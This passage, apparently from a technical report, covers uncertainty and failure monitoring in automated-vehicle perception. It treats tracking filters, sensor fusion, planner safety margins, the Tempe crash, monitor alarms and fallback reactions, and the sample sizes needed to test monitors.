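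In tests, missing nearby or fast vehicles produced a higher PKL but hardly changed the standard nuScenes score. For 75 scenes on which the two scores disagreed, the researchers also asked people recruited online which of two sets of detection errors was more dangerous. Of the 730 answers, 79% agreed with PKL, though the researchers doubted that everyone had understood the task.

PKL depends on how good the planner is. If the planner has learned to ignore pedestrians, PKL doesn't penalise a detector for missing one. Ordinary driving data contain few emergencies, so the planner may react too weakly in the scenes that matter most. Philion and colleagues present PKL as an alternative to context-free scores but don't advocate using it alone. They give the example of a robotaxi, which has to detect people on the pavement accurately even if they don't affect its path.

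Later metrics use the planner's internal calculations in other ways. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) weights errors by how sensitive the car's plan is to each road user. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) measures changes in the planner's expected utility, because an error can lower a manoeuvre's utility without changing which manoeuvre the planner chooses. Any of these scores could supply the weights for failure recall, although they were designed to compare detectors.

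### Where no error label exists

Measuring failure recall requires labelled failures. Nobody can label images of an object that has never been recorded, so a monitor trained or tuned on known errors may have learned nothing useful about it. An OOD detector needs only normal data and can still raise an alarm about such an object, which is the best argument for keeping OOD detection even if failure recall is the right target.

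The critics accept part of this argument. Guérin and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier can't be right about an object from a class it doesn't know, so every correct OOD alarm for such an object is also a caught failure. They recommend including OOD images in tests of failure detection, which few tests do. Jaeger and colleagues accept outlier labels for problems with no defined underlying task. The runway results also support the argument, because the simple image statistics still worked after noise had made the model-scope monitor nearly useless.

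*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that a developer can't state an absolute detection rate for an out-of-distribution detector without representative data from outside the intended scope.

Simple checks for known kinds of misuse are easier to quantify. In the paper's example, a network is meant for use in Germany, and half of all out-of-scope cases occur because the vehicle is in another country. If the car recognises this 99% of the time, it detects at least 49.5% of out-of-scope cases. The 99% can be tested, but the 50% is an estimate based on analysis and expert opinion. A general OOD detector might catch many of the remaining cases, but its developer has no comparable number to put in the safety argument.

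## Carrying uncertainty into tracking, fusion and planning

The detector can pass its uncertainty on to the tracker, the prediction software and the planner, so that the car drives more cautiously as uncertainty grows instead of braking suddenly when it crosses a threshold. For example, if a pedestrian's position is uncertain, the car can leave more room or approach more slowly. This works only if every component passes its uncertainty on and the estimates are roughly right.

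### From a detection to a track

Suppose a person is standing at the kerb ahead, and the planner needs to know how far they are from the car's path. In each frame, the detector measures that distance and predicts a variance for it, using an ensemble or an extra network output. A Kalman filter then combines the measurement with a prediction from earlier frames. If P is the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the measurement:

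gain = P ÷ (P + R)

new position = predicted position + gain × (measured position − predicted position)

new variance = (1 − gain) × P

Between frames, the filter predicts the person's new position from their estimated velocity and increases P, because people can change speed and direction. Real trackers do the same with matrices that cover position, size, velocity and heading.

If P is 1 m² and the detector reports R = 0.25 m², the gain is 0.8 and the new variance is 0.2 m². The filter therefore claims a standard deviation of 0.45 metres. Now suppose that the detector is overconfident and the true measurement variance is 4 m². The real error variance is then:

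0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 4 = 2.6 m²

That is a standard deviation of 1.6 metres, more than three times the value the filter computes and worse than the 1 metre it would have had without the measurement. With the correct R, the gain would have been 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.89 metres.

Two of the detectors that Harakeh and Waslander tested reported less uncertainty as badly placed boxes got worse. Many trackers avoid this problem by using one fixed measurement noise covariance, R, for every detection, but they then give a half-hidden person in spray as much weight as a person in clear view. *UTrack* (2024) reports noticeable tracking gains from passing measured detector uncertainty to simple trackers. *UncertaintyTrack* (2024) also uses the detector's uncertainty in the Kalman filter. It suggests that trackers could discard detections with very uncertain positions, but doing so can make them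 miss real objects.

### Checking the filter against its own measurements

The car can test the filter while driving, without knowing the person's true position. The innovation is the measured position minus the predicted one, and its variance should be P + R. *Kalman Filter Tuning with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) gives the usual test value, the normalised innovation squared:

NIS = innovation² ÷ (P + R)

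For a single measured quantity, NIS should average 1. According to *Weak in the NEES?* (2018), an average above the upper test limit means the filter is overconfident, and an average below the lower limit means it is underconfident. In the example, the filter predicts an innovation variance of 1.25, but the true value is 5, so NIS averages 4.

A single frame is weak evidence that the filter's variances are wrong, because NIS should exceed 3.84 in 5% of frames even when they are correct. In this example, it would exceed 3.84 in about 33% of frames. The average over ten frames would exceed its 95% limit about 92% of the time, if the variances stayed the same and the innovations were independent. Collecting ten frames takes one second at 10 frames per second, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost 14 metres in that time.

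The test can't detect a constant offset. If the detector places the person 1.5 metres too far from the road in every frame, the filter settles on the wrong position and the innovations look normal. A related test, the normalised estimation error squared, would reveal the offset because it uses the true position, but it needs labelled data.

*CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) applied this second test to trackers on the nuScenes driving data, counting how often the error exceeded a limit that a consistent filter would exceed 5% of the time. The tracking score combines missed objects, false tracks and confused identities.

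| How the developers set the variances | Tracking score | Errors over the limit, all classes | Errors over the limit, pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement variance from data, motion variance tuned, per class | 73.5% | 24.6% | 29.4% |
| Both tuned for the tracking score, per class | 73.8% | 93.8% | 94.5% |
| Both tuned for the tracking score, shared by all classes | 73.3% | 96.1% | 97.4% |

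None of the trackers passed. Tuning both variances for the tracking score raised that score by 0.3 percentage points over the most consistent version, but made the uncertainty useless to a planner. For Poly-MOT, a former leader of the nuScenes tracking benchmark, the calculation produced matrices that aren't valid covariances. The 24.6% is probably optimistic, because Osterburg and colleagues tuned and tested on overlapping data.

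### Sensors and frames that share errors

Combining sensors should reduce uncertainty, but the reduction depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose a camera and a lidar each measure the person's position with a variance of 1 m², and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The variance of the average is:

(1 + ρ) ÷ 2

Suppose two sensors each measure a pedestrian's position with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and a filter averages the measurements. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.71 metres. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.95 metres, so the second sensor adds almost nothing. A filter that assumes independence would still calculate 0.71 metres. Errors can be correlated because fog weakens both sensors, or because the same parked van hides half of the pedestrian from both.

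Repeated frames cause the same problem, because the network makes much the same error in each one. If a filter combines ten position measurements of a person standing still, each with a variance of 1 m², and treats them as independent, it computes a standard deviation of about 0.32 metres. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the actual standard deviation is 0.91 metres.

Covariance intersection is a fusion rule for unknown correlations. It takes a weighted average of the inverse variances, with weights that add up to one, instead of adding them:

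1 ÷ fused variance = w ÷ variance A + (1 − w) ÷ variance B

In the example, the fused variance is 1, no better than one sensor's, but it doesn't understate the error, whatever the correlation. In two dimensions, the rule can still reduce uncertainty, for instance when a camera is better at measuring direction and a radar at measuring distance. However, it needs variances from each sensor that don't understate its error, so it wouldn't correct the overconfident detector above.

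### Whether the object exists and what it is

A track can also carry the probability that the object exists. Suppose this probability is r, and the detector finds a real pedestrian with probability d. After a frame with no detection:

new r = r × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − r × d)

If r and d are both 0.9, the probability falls to 0.47 after one empty frame and 0.08 after two. If the person is half hidden and the tracker uses a more realistic d of 0.3, the probability falls only to 0.86 and then 0.82. The formula treats misses in consecutive frames as independent, which they rarely are, so a tracker that uses the average detection rate could delete a real person within two frames. If no sensor ever detects a person, the tracker never creates a track for them.

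Class probabilities matter because prediction software predicts different movements for a pedestrian, a cyclist and a car. If the network gives two classes similar probabilities, the tracker can keep both probabilities instead of a single label that may flip from frame to frame.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report shows how the car's software lost information between tracking and prediction. The table gives the main steps.

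| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
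| 1.5 s | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. The software treated objects of class "other" as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. The sensors had tracked the woman across the road for more than four seconds before the software predicted she would be fully in the car's path.

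A track with class probabilities could have kept a single history of the pedestrian's positions throughout. That history would have shown her moving sideways towards the car's lane whichever class was right, so the car could have predicted a collision without recognising her as a pedestrian. Its planner would still have needed to treat an unclassified moving object as a possible hazard.

The lost history was one of several causes. When the software detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was concerned about false alarms. The operator was watching a video on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture.

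After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. That version also classified the woman correctly and allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so the simulation doesn't show how much the retained history contributed.

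### Predicting where the pedestrian will go

Most prediction networks use only the most likely position of each road user and ignore the tracker's variance. In *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*, Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021) added the variance as an input to an existing predictor, Trajectron++. They found that this alone isn't enough, because the usual training loss rewards a very narrow distribution centred on the true future position, so they added a second loss term that penalises predictions whose spread differs from the tracker's.

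In a test on nuScenes vehicles with a real detector and tracker, the method reduced the average error of the predicted position three seconds ahead from 3.66 to 3.09 metres. A region of three standard deviations should contain the true position about 99% of the time. The reported rate was 21% with Trajectron++ and 67% with the new method, which is a large improvement but still badly overconfident.

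A version trained only on the added term reached 95%, with almost the same position error, 3.13 metres. Ivanovic and colleagues prefer the combined loss because the wider predictions sometimes extended into other lanes and onto pavements. For a safety margin, the wider predictions may be better. The test used the AB3DMOT tracker, whose variances Osterburg and colleagues describe as seemingly arbitrary choices, so the predictor may have learned from poor uncertainty estimates.

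Some cars estimate lane lines and road edges from their own sensors instead of using a stored map, and these estimates can be uncertain too. *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction* (2024) added an uncertainty output to three networks that make such estimates and passed it to two trajectory predictors. It reports best-case gains of 15% to 50% for training and prediction. But *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025) found that with one of those predictors, DenseTNT, earlier uncertainty methods generally did worse than using no uncertainty. Its own method adjusts how map uncertainty is used based on the vehicle's motion, and it beat the earlier methods in nearly all combinations.

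### Planning with a limit on collision probability

A planner can use these predictions through a chance constraint, a rule that the probability of a collision must stay below a limit such as 1%. Suppose the filter places the person at the kerb 2.5 metres from the car's path, and the car will pass in one second. If the person's sideways velocity has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, one second adds 0.25 m² to the position variance:

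| | Claimed by the filter | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Variance now | 0.20 m² | 2.60 m² |
| Variance in one second | 0.45 m² | 2.85 m² |
| Standard deviation in one second | 0.67 m | 1.69 m |
| Probability that the person is in the path | 0.01% | 7% |

Based on the claimed variance, the planner would continue at 50 km/h, although the real variance means it should already have slowed down or moved over. With moderate braking of 3 m/s², the car can stop within the remaining 14 metres only if it is travelling at 33 km/h or less.

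A chance constraint can be looser or stricter than its stated probability suggests. A limit of 1% at each of ten time steps allows a total risk of up to 10%. Some planners use a simpler rule that keeps the car out of an ellipse containing the other road user with, for example, 95% probability, enlarged by the size of both vehicles. This rule is stricter than necessary, because the remaining 5% is spread all around the ellipse and a car just outside one edge would usually have a collision risk much lower than 5%. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule but describes the region as the smallest that guarantees the chosen probability.

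The planner was tested with three predictors in nuPlan, a driving simulation in which the other vehicles react to the car. HAICU is a version of Trajectron++ that also takes class probabilities as input. The table gives results for eight-second plans. Higher values are better for overall score and progress, and time to collision measures safety margin.

| Predictor | Overall score | Progress | Time to collision |
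|---|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 0.79 | 0.68 | 2.5 s |
| Trajectron++ | 0.55 | 0.43 | 1.2 s |
| Constant velocity, fixed variance | 0.72 | 0.77 | 1.7 s |

Shah and colleagues conclude that passing on class uncertainty improves planning, but nuPlan supplies no class probabilities, so HAICU had none in this test. The results compare two trained predictors rather than driving with and without class uncertainty. HAICU's lead of 0.07 over the constant-velocity rule could also be due to chance, because each score has a standard error of 0.04.

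Their test of the variance itself is more informative. Dividing HAICU's predicted covariances by three raised the score from 0.73 to 0.77, while multiplying by five lowered it to 0.64. They infer that HAICU's predictions were too cautious, though the strict ellipse rule may also have contributed. Narrowing the predictions also cut time to collision from 3.2 to 2.4 seconds, so the better score came with a smaller safety margin.

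Conformal prediction can replace the assumed distribution with margins based on measured errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses it to build regions around the predicted positions of highway vehicles, with a separate coverage target for each look-ahead time. If planning requires a 90% probability that ten time steps are all covered, a simple safe choice is 99% coverage at each step. People also react to the car, so if the new margins change how it drives, pedestrians may behave differently from those in the calibration data, and the coverage guarantee may no longer hold.

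Larger margins can also leave the planner with no acceptable path. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) reports collisions in 36% of 100 simulated trials with a planner that did not account for uncertainty, and in 10% with a chance-constrained planner. The chance-constrained planner had no feasible solution 14.2% of the time. The paper's method, which passes uncertainty through every stage and builds safe regions that always leave a solution, had no collisions and always had a feasible solution. However, zero collisions in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and the hardware tests used small wheeled robots.

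### Safety filters with a growing margin

A safety filter sits between the planner and the controls and changes a command only when it would be unsafe. One common type uses a control barrier function h, which is positive when the car is safe, and limits how fast h may fall. For example, let h be the distance to an obstacle minus 2 metres, and let it shrink by at most half its value per second. At 12 metres from the obstacle, h is 10 and the filter allows up to 5 m/s. If the measured distance could be wrong by 4 metres, the filter must use the worst case, where h is 6, and allows only up to 3 m/s.

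Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, make that margin grow with the network's epistemic uncertainty:

margin = largest calibration ratio × uncertainty score

The ratio is the perception error divided by the uncertainty score, measured on familiar data after removing outliers. The score came from either an ensemble or SCOD, the single-network method also used in the semantic anomaly tests. In simulation, a small car with a lidar had to drive around one stationary obstacle. Its network had trained only on small round obstacles, but the test used large squares, triangles and stars, with 1,000 runs for each filter.

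| Safety filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Margin from SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Margin from an ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The ensemble was slightly better at recognising unfamiliar obstacles, with an AUROC of 0.997 against 0.956, but the car got stuck in two-thirds of the runs that used it. The ensemble's uncertainty score rose so sharply on unfamiliar shapes that the margin left no room to pass. The size of the uncertainty therefore matters to a planner or safety filter, as well as how it ranks obstacles.

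SCOD's 0% collision rate is less reassuring than it looks. The method's interval for the obstacle's distance contained the true distance only 21% of the time, so the margin usually didn't cover the error. SCOD takes its scaling from conformal prediction, but the conformal guarantee doesn't extend to unfamiliar shapes. The method was also sensitive to outliers in the calibration data. When Yun and Azizan removed fewer of them, the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96% to 28%.

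In a second simulation, a walking robot with a camera approached a cube in dense fog. It collided in 97% of runs without the margin and in none of the 100 runs with it. Both tests used a single obstacle, and the network always estimated its position, so they don't show what happens when a network misses a pedestrian entirely.

### The price of caution and of a Gaussian

Getting stuck is harmless in a simulation, but on the road a car that crawls past every uncertain shape obstructs traffic and risks rear-end collisions. One remedy is to react only to uncertainty that could change how the car should drive. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) samples possible versions of the scene and estimates how much better the plan would be if the car knew which one was true. Whether a distant shape on the pavement is a person or a post may make no difference to the plan, but the same doubt about a shape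 at the kerb could change the car's speed. The estimate doesn't account for dangers that appear in none of the sampled scenes.

Most of the calculations in this section also assume Gaussian errors. Under a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.45 metres, an error of more than 2.25 metres has a probability below one in a million, but a tracker can make an error that large by confusing two people who walk past each other. A single Gaussian is also a poor description of a choice between two actions. If a pedestrian is equally likely to wait at the kerb or step 2 metres into the road, the Gaussian is centred 1 metre into the road, where the pedestrian will probably not be. Predictors such as Trajectron++ therefore use a mixture of several Gaussians, but this helps only if one of them represents the step into the road.

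End-to-end networks, which turn sensor data into predicted movements or a driving plan in one system, avoid some of these problems. They don't have to reduce each object to one label and one Gaussian, so they might have kept the information that Uber's software discarded. But they handle uncertainty about an object's position only implicitly. Ivanovic and colleagues point out that this makes the effects of that uncertainty hard to analyse or probe. An engineer can't run an innovation test on a network with no explicit prediction, measurement or variance. A developer can add outputs for positions and variances, but would also have to show that the driving plan depends on them.

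## Acting on an alarm in time

In the steering example, the current check ends with a relay that cuts power to the motor, so the motor can no longer steer the car. A perception alarm can't trigger a similar shutdown, because a car whose pedestrian detector may be unreliable at 50 km/h still needs some perception to steer, brake and find somewhere to stop. Hodge and colleagues therefore want developers to specify the response to an alert at the deployment stage, including the immediate action, an assessment of the alert's impact and the steps to correct the problem.

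### Reactions and the perception they need

The last two reactions in the table lead to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for a vehicle that cannot continue its trip safely.

| Reaction | What it still needs | When it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A rough view of the traffic behind | The hazard is already too close |
| Leave a larger gap | A reliable track of the vehicle ahead | The hazard is a person the detector missed |
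| Rely on another sensor | A sensor that detects the hazard by itself | Fog or a parked van affects both sensors |
| Ask the driver | An attentive driver, and safe driving until they take over | The hazard appears suddenly |
| Call remote staff | Working cameras, a data connection and a safe place to wait | The car has to act within seconds |
| Stop in the lane | The lane's position and a clear path ahead | Fast traffic follows closely |
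| Pull over | Also a free space at the roadside | The suspect detector has to find that space |

*Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) gives an example of stopping in the lane as a last resort. A car meets an obstacle, such as a parked vehicle, and can change lanes or stop behind it. The software predicts how far the car might drift sideways during each manoeuvre. A car 1.96 metres wide in a lane 3.47 metres wide has about 0.75 metres to spare on each side. If the predicted drift is too large for every manoeuvre, the car brakes to a controlled stop in its lane. This fallback is designed for uncertainty about the car's control, and it depends on the car having located the lane correctly and on nobody standing in it. An alarm about the pedestrian detector puts the second condition in doubt.

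### A time budget at 50 km/h

Suppose a person comes into view in the lane of a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). The monitor checks 10 frames per second, and the car brakes only after three flagged frames.

| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first frame that shows the person | up to 0.1 s | 1.4 m |
| Wait for two more frames | 0.2 s | 2.8 m |
| Build up brake pressure | 0.2 s | 2.8 m |
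| Brake at 6 m/s² | 2.3 s | 16.1 m |
| Total | 2.8 s | 23 m |

If the person is 20 metres away, the car hits them at about 22 km/h. Waiting for the second and third frames to confirm a detection removes some false alarms, but without that wait the car would hit the person at about 6 km/h. These speeds ignore computing time and assume a dry road.

At constant speed, the car would cover the 23 metres in 1.7 seconds, so the person has to be visible at least that long before the car would reach them.

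A driver needs far more warning. If the driver takes four seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake (an assumed figure), the car travels 56 metres before it begins to slow and 72 metres in total, so the warning has to come at least 5.2 seconds ahead. That may be possible for a distant fog bank, but not for someone stepping out from behind a van. In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the alert came immediately before impact or not at all.

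A weak early warning can still help if the car slows down, as it does with the planners in the previous section when uncertainty grows. From 30 km/h, the same confirmation and braking take only 10 metres.

### Warnings seconds before a crash

Some researchers test monitors on whole drives in a simulator, where the car's steering determines what its camera sees next. The monitor has to predict a crash or a departure from the road instead of an error in a single frame. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) tested a monitor called SelfOracle this way. Three networks trained in sunshine steered a car around three tracks in the Udacity simulator at up to 30 mph (48 km/h), and the researchers added darkness, rain, snow and fog. SelfOracle reconstructed each camera image with an autoencoder and raised an alarm when the reconstruction error,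 averaged over recent frames, was too high. An alarm counted only if it came more than four seconds before the failure.

The version with the highest recall caught 405 of 526 failures (77%). It wrongly flagged 4.6% of the three-second windows in normal conditions, which means roughly 55 false alarms an hour in good weather. In altered conditions, it wrongly flagged 11.9% of the uneventful windows. The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false alarm rate of 1%, but this version caught only 56% of failures when the threshold was set for 1%.

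SelfOracle's performance declined only slightly when the alarm had to come about six seconds before a failure. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the test tracks nearly always contained many unusual features. If so, the alarms came early because the rain or darkness had begun early. Such an alarm is a reasonable cue to slow down, but it does little to predict whether the car will fail at the next bend.

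*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared SelfOracle with ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout in the same simulator. For ensembles and dropout, the uncertainty score was the variance of the predicted steering angles. The comparison also included ThirdEye, a monitor that uses maps of where the network attends in the image. The 265 failures came from three groups of drives, which were extreme weather, milder weather, and sunny weather with networks that had deliberate training faults. The table averages the results over the three groups.

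| Monitor | Failures caught 1 s ahead | Failures caught 3 s ahead | Alarms that were correct, 3 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 84% | 71% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 84% | 89% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 83% | 34% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 64% | 53% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 82% | 24% |

In the budget above, three seconds would be enough for automatic braking, but not for the driver who needs four seconds to react. The five-network ensemble took 2.5 milliseconds per image because the steering networks are tiny compared with an object detector.

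The ensembles did best in extreme weather, where they caught every failure three seconds ahead. In milder weather, the ensembles of 5 and 50 networks caught only 70%. Even in extreme weather, only 42% of the five-network ensemble's alarms were correct, although according to the abstract, ensembles detect most failures without any false alarms, even with few networks. The thresholds were set to produce false alarms in 0.1% of normal windows. If a car achieved that rate with one-second windows, it would raise about four false alarms an hour.

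Both studies scored recorded drives, so no car braked in response to an alarm. Grewal and colleagues also had to retrain the steering network for the uncertainty methods, so the networks in the ensemble were apparently not the ones that had driven off the road.

### Judging an alarm by the whole vehicle

An alarm about rain is useful only if the rain makes the car drive badly. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that, for robots in general, unfamiliar data matter through their effect on the decisions of the whole system. For example, a delivery drone may crash if it fails to detect a nearby tree, but it is unlikely to hit an unfamiliar bird that it fails to detect far away.

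In this view, the monitor should use all the robot's sensors to predict poor decisions before a failure occurs. The robot must still act when its monitor detects a problem, so Sinha and colleagues want engineers to design the monitor, the planner and the fallback together. Their example is a drone that must not make its emergency landing on a busy road.

Errors also tend to persist during a drive, partly because the weather may stay the same for the whole trip. The developer therefore needs to know how many consecutive misses the vehicle can tolerate. For example, if the detector misses a person 20 metres ahead for one second, a car at 30 km/h can still stop in time, but a car at 50 km/h can't.

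*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) supports the argument with a test on VAD, a network that plans a path directly from camera images. A novelty score based on the front camera's features predicted planning failures with an AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance. A monitor trained on the network's internal planning features did much better, but a simpler monitor that used information such as the car's motion, planned path and navigation command did better still. For heading errors, the navigation command alone reached an AUROC of 0.795, because these errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns. A monitor can therefore score well on heading errors by recognising turns, even if it cannot tell which turns the network has planned badly.

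Judging the whole vehicle makes the result depend on the planner, the brakes and the speed, so a developer who changes any of them has to test the monitor again. Signals closer to the car's behaviour may also come later, leaving less time to react.

### Monitors that read the planner

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a small monitor to predict collisions, traffic-rule violations and departures from the route. Its inputs are the internal representations of other road users, the car's plan and the map in three end-to-end driving networks. They tested it in the CARLA simulator on routes that were not in its training data. At a false alarm rate of 5% per frame, it warned of 50% to 73% of failures in the two seconds before they happened.

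The monitor gave an average of 0.7 to 1.2 seconds' warning across all failures, counting missed ones as zero, or about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds for the failures it caught. This is about the minimum warning needed to stop from 50 km/h before hitting a stationary object, so many of the warnings would have come too late to prevent a collision at that speed. With thresholds fixed in advance, the monitor still caught 69% to 72% of failures on new routes from the same benchmark, with false alarm rates between 2.7% and 6.4%. Liang and colleagues say the response to alerts still needs assessing.

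*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that can trigger braking. The monitor uses the planner's internal features and the predicted paths of other road users to estimate whether the planned path will lead to a collision. In NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates realistic sensor data for dangerous encounters, the car braked to a standstill whenever the estimated risk was high. The collision rate of the driving network UniAD fell from 63.9% to 23.7%.

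This is much stronger evidence than a detection rate, because the measured benefit accounts for every delay in the simulated reaction. But about half of the samples in the NeuroNCAP test were collisions, so needless braking had little chance to do harm. On ordinary recorded drives from nuScenes, with the threshold set to catch half of the colliding plans, 47% to 63% of alarms were correct, depending on the planner.

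### The cost of stopping

A needless stop can itself cause a crash. Suppose a car follows one second behind another at 50 km/h, a gap of 13.9 metres, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake equally hard, the follower would need a gap of 20.8 metres to avoid hitting the car in front. The hypothetical example in the section on measuring monitors had about 2,500 false episodes for every hazardous failure. If the car braked hard in every false episode, and more than one in 2,500 of those stops caused a crash as serious as one from a hazardous failure, the monitor would do more harm than good.

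Stopping can also leave the car stuck. *AutoAgent0* (2026) tested several monitors around one driving network in CARLA, on 160 routes with one run each. One monitor slowed the car when the network's scores for its candidate paths showed high uncertainty. With it, the share of successful routes fell from 63.8% to 46.3% overall and from 52.5% to 32.5% on routes with unfamiliar situations, though the driving score hardly changed. The paper's developers adapted the competing monitors themselves, so a better-tuned version might reduce success less.

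Their own system checks each planned path against rules and looks for another manoeuvre if it rejects them all. They added its parts one at a time.

| System | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With rule checks and a cautious fallback | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With a second check of what is in the scene | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 0.145 | 83.4% |

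The rule checks prevented most collisions but slightly reduced the number of successful routes, because the car had no alternative when it rejected a path. Better perception reduced collisions and increased the number of successful routes. Recovery manoeuvres, such as driving around an obstacle or reversing, got more cars to their destination, but collisions rose to almost three times their lowest level. A vision-language model chooses these manoeuvres and takes seconds to do so, so they suit a car that has already stopped. In some runs of the comparison, a warning was too brief to trigger any intervention, which is the risk of waiting for several flagged frames before acting.

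### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo programs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in requests that created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

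The cars could recognise a dark signal, so the problem was their reaction rather than perception in the usual sense. They requested help from staff, which works for one car at a time but can create a queue when many cars do it at once. Waymo hasn't said how many requests it received or how long the cars waited, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose 20 staff need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 2,400 an hour. If 800 cars each send one request every four hours, the staff receive 200 an hour and are mostly idle. If a power cut makes every car send one every 15 minutes, 3,200 arrive each hour, and after one hour a new request waits 20 minutes.

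The same event can also disable the connection the fallback depends on. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could be a safety risk in an earthquake, flood or fire. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may therefore have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

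Waymo paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It explained that the confirmation rule dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. Its software update gives the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce confirmation requests, but it also removes some human checks in outages like this one, in which, Waymo notes, police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions.

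An out-of-distribution detector could cause the same kind of surge. If every car in a fleet runs the same network with the same threshold, the first snowfall of the winter or a faulty software update could trigger alarms in all of them within minutes. A single car's average alarm rate is therefore a poor basis for deciding how many remote staff a fleet needs or how many cars can safely stop on the same street.

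## Testing and verifying the monitor itself

An engineer can test the steering system's check on motor current by sending too much current through the motor and timing the relay's response. A perception monitor is harder to test because nobody can make a network miss a pedestrian on command. The monitor is also often a trained network, which can fail even when nothing is broken. Hodge and colleagues want independent testers to verify learned components on data that the developers could not use for training. Finding suitable failures to test a monitor on takes most of the work.

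### From a requirement to a test set

A testable requirement sets limits for failure recall, false alarms per hour and delay, and states the conditions in which they apply. For example, in daylight, the pedestrian detector's monitor might have to flag at least 90% of the episodes in which the detector misses a person in the car's lane within 50 metres (the numbers here are invented). It would have to do so within 0.3 seconds and raise at most one false alarm in ten hours. The monitor has to meet all three limits with the same threshold.

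The test set needs episodes in which the detector failed. To find them, the developer runs the detector on recorded drives and compares its output with labels made by people or derived from lidar or later frames. If the detector first draws a box around a person at 15 metres, the earlier frames probably show the same person without a box. The developer must not use the monitor's own alarms to find failures, because they would reveal only the failures the monitor catches, and measured recall would be 100%.

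Similar recordings have to stay together when data is split into training and test sets. Dario and colleagues split their runway images by runway, with 22 runways for training and 5 others for validation, because images of one runway are too similar to divide at random. They also found that only 64% of the dataset's 12,212 training images lay inside the operational design domain they had defined, and removed the rest. Car data could be split by street or by whole drive. The developer should also withhold complete conditions from training, such as one city, one season or one camera position.

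The alarm threshold needs to be chosen on data separate from the training and test sets. If it is chosen on the test set, it may fit peculiarities of those recordings, and the measured recall will then be too high.

### How many failures a test needs

If a monitor's true recall is r, the chance that it catches all of n independent failures is rⁿ. To support a claim of recall r with 95% confidence when the monitor misses none, the developer needs enough failures to bring that chance down to 5%:

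n = log 0.05 ÷ log r, rounded up

For 90% recall this gives 29 failures, and for 99% it gives 299. A test that allows a few misses needs more.

| Misses allowed | Failures needed for 90% recall | Failures needed for 99% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

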